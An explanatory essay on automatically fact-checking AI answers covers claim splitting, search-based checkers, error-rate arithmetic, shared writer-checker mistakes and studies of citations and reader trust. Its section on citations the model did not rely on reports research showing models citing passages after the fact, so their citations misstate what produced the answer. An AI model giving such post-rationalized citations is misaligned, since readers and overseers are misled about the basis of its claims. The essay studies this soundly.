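Suppose an assistant writes, "Maria Lund, who studied history, has run the library since January 2026." A checker first splits the sentence into single claims, such as "Maria Lund studied history" and "Maria Lund runs the library". It then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. If not, the system can delete the claim, revise it or flag it for the reader. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a checker for financial questions, explains that the splitting comes first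 because a judge that looks at a whole answer can miss an unsupported figure when the rest is well supported.

Splitting an answer into separate claims introduces few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 were hard to interpret alone, as "She took over in January" would be. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages from veterinary answers, but correcting them by hand barely changed the scores. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) raises the concern that splitting can make the final verdict worse if the evidence doesn't match each smaller claim.

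FActScore, from 2023, popularized this procedure for grading biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with web searches. Their system, SAFE, has a language model write search queries for each claim, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) presents a successor, BAFE, which looks in Wikipedia first and uses Google as a backup. BAFE agreed with the majority of three human judges on 89.3% of claims, compared with 84.5% for SAFE, and cost less than a seventh as much. It ran one search per claim, while SAFE ran five that often returned the same results.

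Long research reports are harder to check. The agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) divides a report into parts and picks out statements about numbers, dates, places and people. It runs its own searches rather than relying only on the report's citations, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. In *DeepFact* (2026), a checker built for such reports judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best older pipeline and 69.1% for the best general research agent. The general agent cost about $0.18 per claim, or $18 for a report with 100 claims. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 without improving its accuracy.

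### Answers before and after checking

*FactCorrector* (2026) reports the accuracy of four models' answers before and after correction. Its method raised factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, by an average of 21 percentage points. Two rival methods raised it by 17 and 16 points, but a third, CRITIC, made the answers of OpenAI's open-weight model less accurate.

Precision doesn't show how many true claims a checker removes. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. If the system deletes everything the checker rejects, it removes 8 false claims and 4.5 true ones. That leaves 85.5 true claims and 2 false ones, so the error rate is

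$$\frac{2}{85.5 + 2} = 2.3\%$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, at a cost of about one true claim for every two false ones removed.

This hypothetical checker is better than the one in *DeepFact*. A checker that was 83.4% accurate on both true and false claims would reduce the error rate to 2.2% but delete about 15 true claims. Flagging claims instead of deleting them would avoid that loss, but about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

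Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the model writing the answers improves. If only one claim in 100 is false, the first checker deletes about six true claims for every false one. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of about 1% when it wrote biographies with browsing, so in such answers it would be better to revise or flag claims that fail the check than to delete them automatically.

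### When the writer and the checker share a mistake

A model can check facts well without knowing them, as long as it has good evidence. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models to write the author's biography and listed every false statement they made. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors when writing the biography. But when Monperrus gave it the list and asked which of the errors appeared in each text, it found 87.5% of them, and 98.7% of the errors it reported were really there. As Monperrus points out, this method cannot find an error that isn't on the list.

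A checker that searches the web has a similar weakness. In the library example, a writer might find the 2024 news article and state that Paul Okoro runs the library. If the checker finds the same article, it will mark the claim as supported, even though Lund returned in January 2026.

The table repeats the calculation for 100 claims, 10 of them false, but now the writer takes some of the false claims from pages that the checker also uses. We assume the checker accepts all of those and catches 80% of the other false claims.

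| False claims from shared pages | False claims removed | False claims left | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.5% |

In the last row, checking makes the answer slightly worse, because the checker removes 4.5 true claims and no false ones.

A model that writes an answer and a model that checks it are probably most likely to share a mistake when the source looks reliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer from a source, and varied how reliable the prompt said the source was. The source misled Google's Gemma 1.3% of the time when described as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while the rates for GPT and Qwen hardly changed. Deferring to a source described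 as 90% reliable can be sensible, but if the writer and the checker both do so, they will repeat the source's mistakes.

Even if a different model checks the answer, it can still miss an error in the source when it reads the same page as the model that wrote the answer. Excluding the writing model's sources from the checker's search, or requiring a second source, would help more. Even then, several websites may have copied the same mistake, or the excluded page may be the only correct source.

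### Citations the model did not rely on

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model may know from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write the answer, and then look for a passage that mentions Berlin. The researchers call this post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and searching for citations afterward.

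A citation is correct but unfaithful when the source supports the answer but the assistant didn't use it to produce the answer. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it does matter when a source changes. If an assistant names the head of a library from memory and then cites the staff page, correcting the page may not correct the answer, which removes one of the main advantages of keeping facts in an index.

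Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

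The 55% figure is hard to interpret because the model might have cited those documents again without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that left the phrase out. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and checked whether it cited the altered passage for the specific claim the phrase was copied from. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

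With passages that were retrieved but not cited, this happened for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models and counting methods, so the gap doesn't show that citations have become more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did worse by 3 percentage points on the web-page set. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches. Still, rewarding a model for the right answer does not reward it for citing the passage it used. Khan and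 Bhuyan suggest penalizing the model during training whenever a citation follows an added phrase.

The altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it explains the result. The experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't measure how often the models answered from memory.

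### Whether citations raise readers' trust

In two randomized experiments, citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were useless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans results from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including inflation and vaccines. Links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase in trust was statistically significant on only three of the nine topics.

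*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The software took the citations either from a web search on the finished answer or at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. When people inspected random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.6 out of 10, about the same as the 7.7 for answers with no citations. Inspection seems to have removed the trust that irrelevant citations added, although the people who looked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

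*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes in which users of AI search tools compared two answers to their own question. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the citations supported the claims. Having more irrelevant citations predicted winning a vote almost as well as having more supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. This is only a correlation, so something else about the answers may have won the votes.

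Displaying sources does not always increase trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants did not rate answers with source icons as significantly more trustworthy than answers without them. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. They saw only a screenshot, so they had no links to open.

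### How often people open sources, and whether it helps

People rarely open the sources during ordinary searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study counted at most three cited links per overview, so it may have missed a few clicks.

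Participants in experiments open sources more often. In the study by Ding and colleagues, they inspected citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any, with hovering over a citation counted as inspecting it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the click rate was only about 12% for ChatGPT, the chatbot with the highest engagement.

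People describe themselves as more careful. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they sometimes verified answers, but only 14 people said they always did. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in 50 still verifies sometimes, and many people check by running a separate search.

Opening a source seems to improve judgment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers added links to sources to some of the system's answers. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were correct.

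| AI system's answer | No links | Links, none opened | At least one link opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Participants chose whether to open links, so those who did may have done better partly because they were more careful or more interested. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which makes this a favorable test of checking sources. Even so, people who opened a link after a wrong AI answer got the question wrong 63% of the time.

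The middle column is higher than the first, so links may help even people who don't open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the credibility of the linked sites may explain much of the benefit. If so, links to reputable but irrelevant pages could mislead people.

Showing the evidence beside the claim may work better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind them. With these links, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues also preferred excerpts to bare links, because excerpts take less effort to check.

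### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how much readers rely on an answer, and trustworthiness is how much they should. A checker that cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.3% makes answers more trustworthy even if no reader notices. An invented link raises trust without making the answer more accurate.

Links to sources should help readers accept right answers more often than wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants agreed with 67.2% of an AI system's right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones when it gave no explanation or links. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. With links, agreement rose to 73.4% for right answers and fell to 68.2% for wrong ones. Links therefore helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but participants still accepted most of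 the wrong answers.

Supporters of checking argue that it lets readers find errors and trace each claim to a source. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI-generated report stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the closing date as November 3. Anyone who opened the page could see that the mistake was the report's and not the government's. Without the citation, a reader would have had to find the right page first.

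Critics reply that checking covers only claims that the available sources address. Software that deletes every claim it cannot confirm will remove true statements about obscure subjects. If it keeps unconfirmed claims, an answer labeled "checked" may include claims that nobody could check. An answer can also mislead even when every claim in it passes, for example by listing a drug's benefits but leaving out a dangerous side effect.

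The critics' other worry, false assurance, matters most when the writer and the checker share mistakes. Suppose readers normally accept half of all false claims, so they accept five of the ten in the earlier example. If the checker leaves only two, readers are better off even if they accept both. But if six of the ten come from shared pages, the checker misses all six and a fifth of the other four, leaving an average of 6.8. If trust in the checker leads readers to accept 75% of these, they accept 5.1, slightly more than without checking.

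### A trial that could settle the dispute

The best test would measure readers' decisions instead of their trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is a good starting point. It measured how accurately and quickly participants judged answers that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly gave participants the original article, the three most relevant passages or an AI explanation.

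A larger trial could randomly assign people to see either software-checked or unchecked answers, and show half of each group the supporting passages. Some errors should conflict with reliable pages, and others should come from mistaken pages that the checker also finds. Some participants should see a "checked" label on unchecked answers, to isolate the label's effect. The researchers would count the false claims people accepted, the true claims they rejected, and the true claims the checker deleted before people could see them. They would also measure how long people took.

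The supporters would be right if checking led people to accept fewer false claims, including when some errors came from shared pages, and to reject few true ones. The critics would be right if the label alone made people accept more false claims, and this outweighed the errors that checking removed. The trial should also run inside a real search product, because people in experiments open sources far more often than people searching at home. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such a trial, and doubt that the companies would publish the results.
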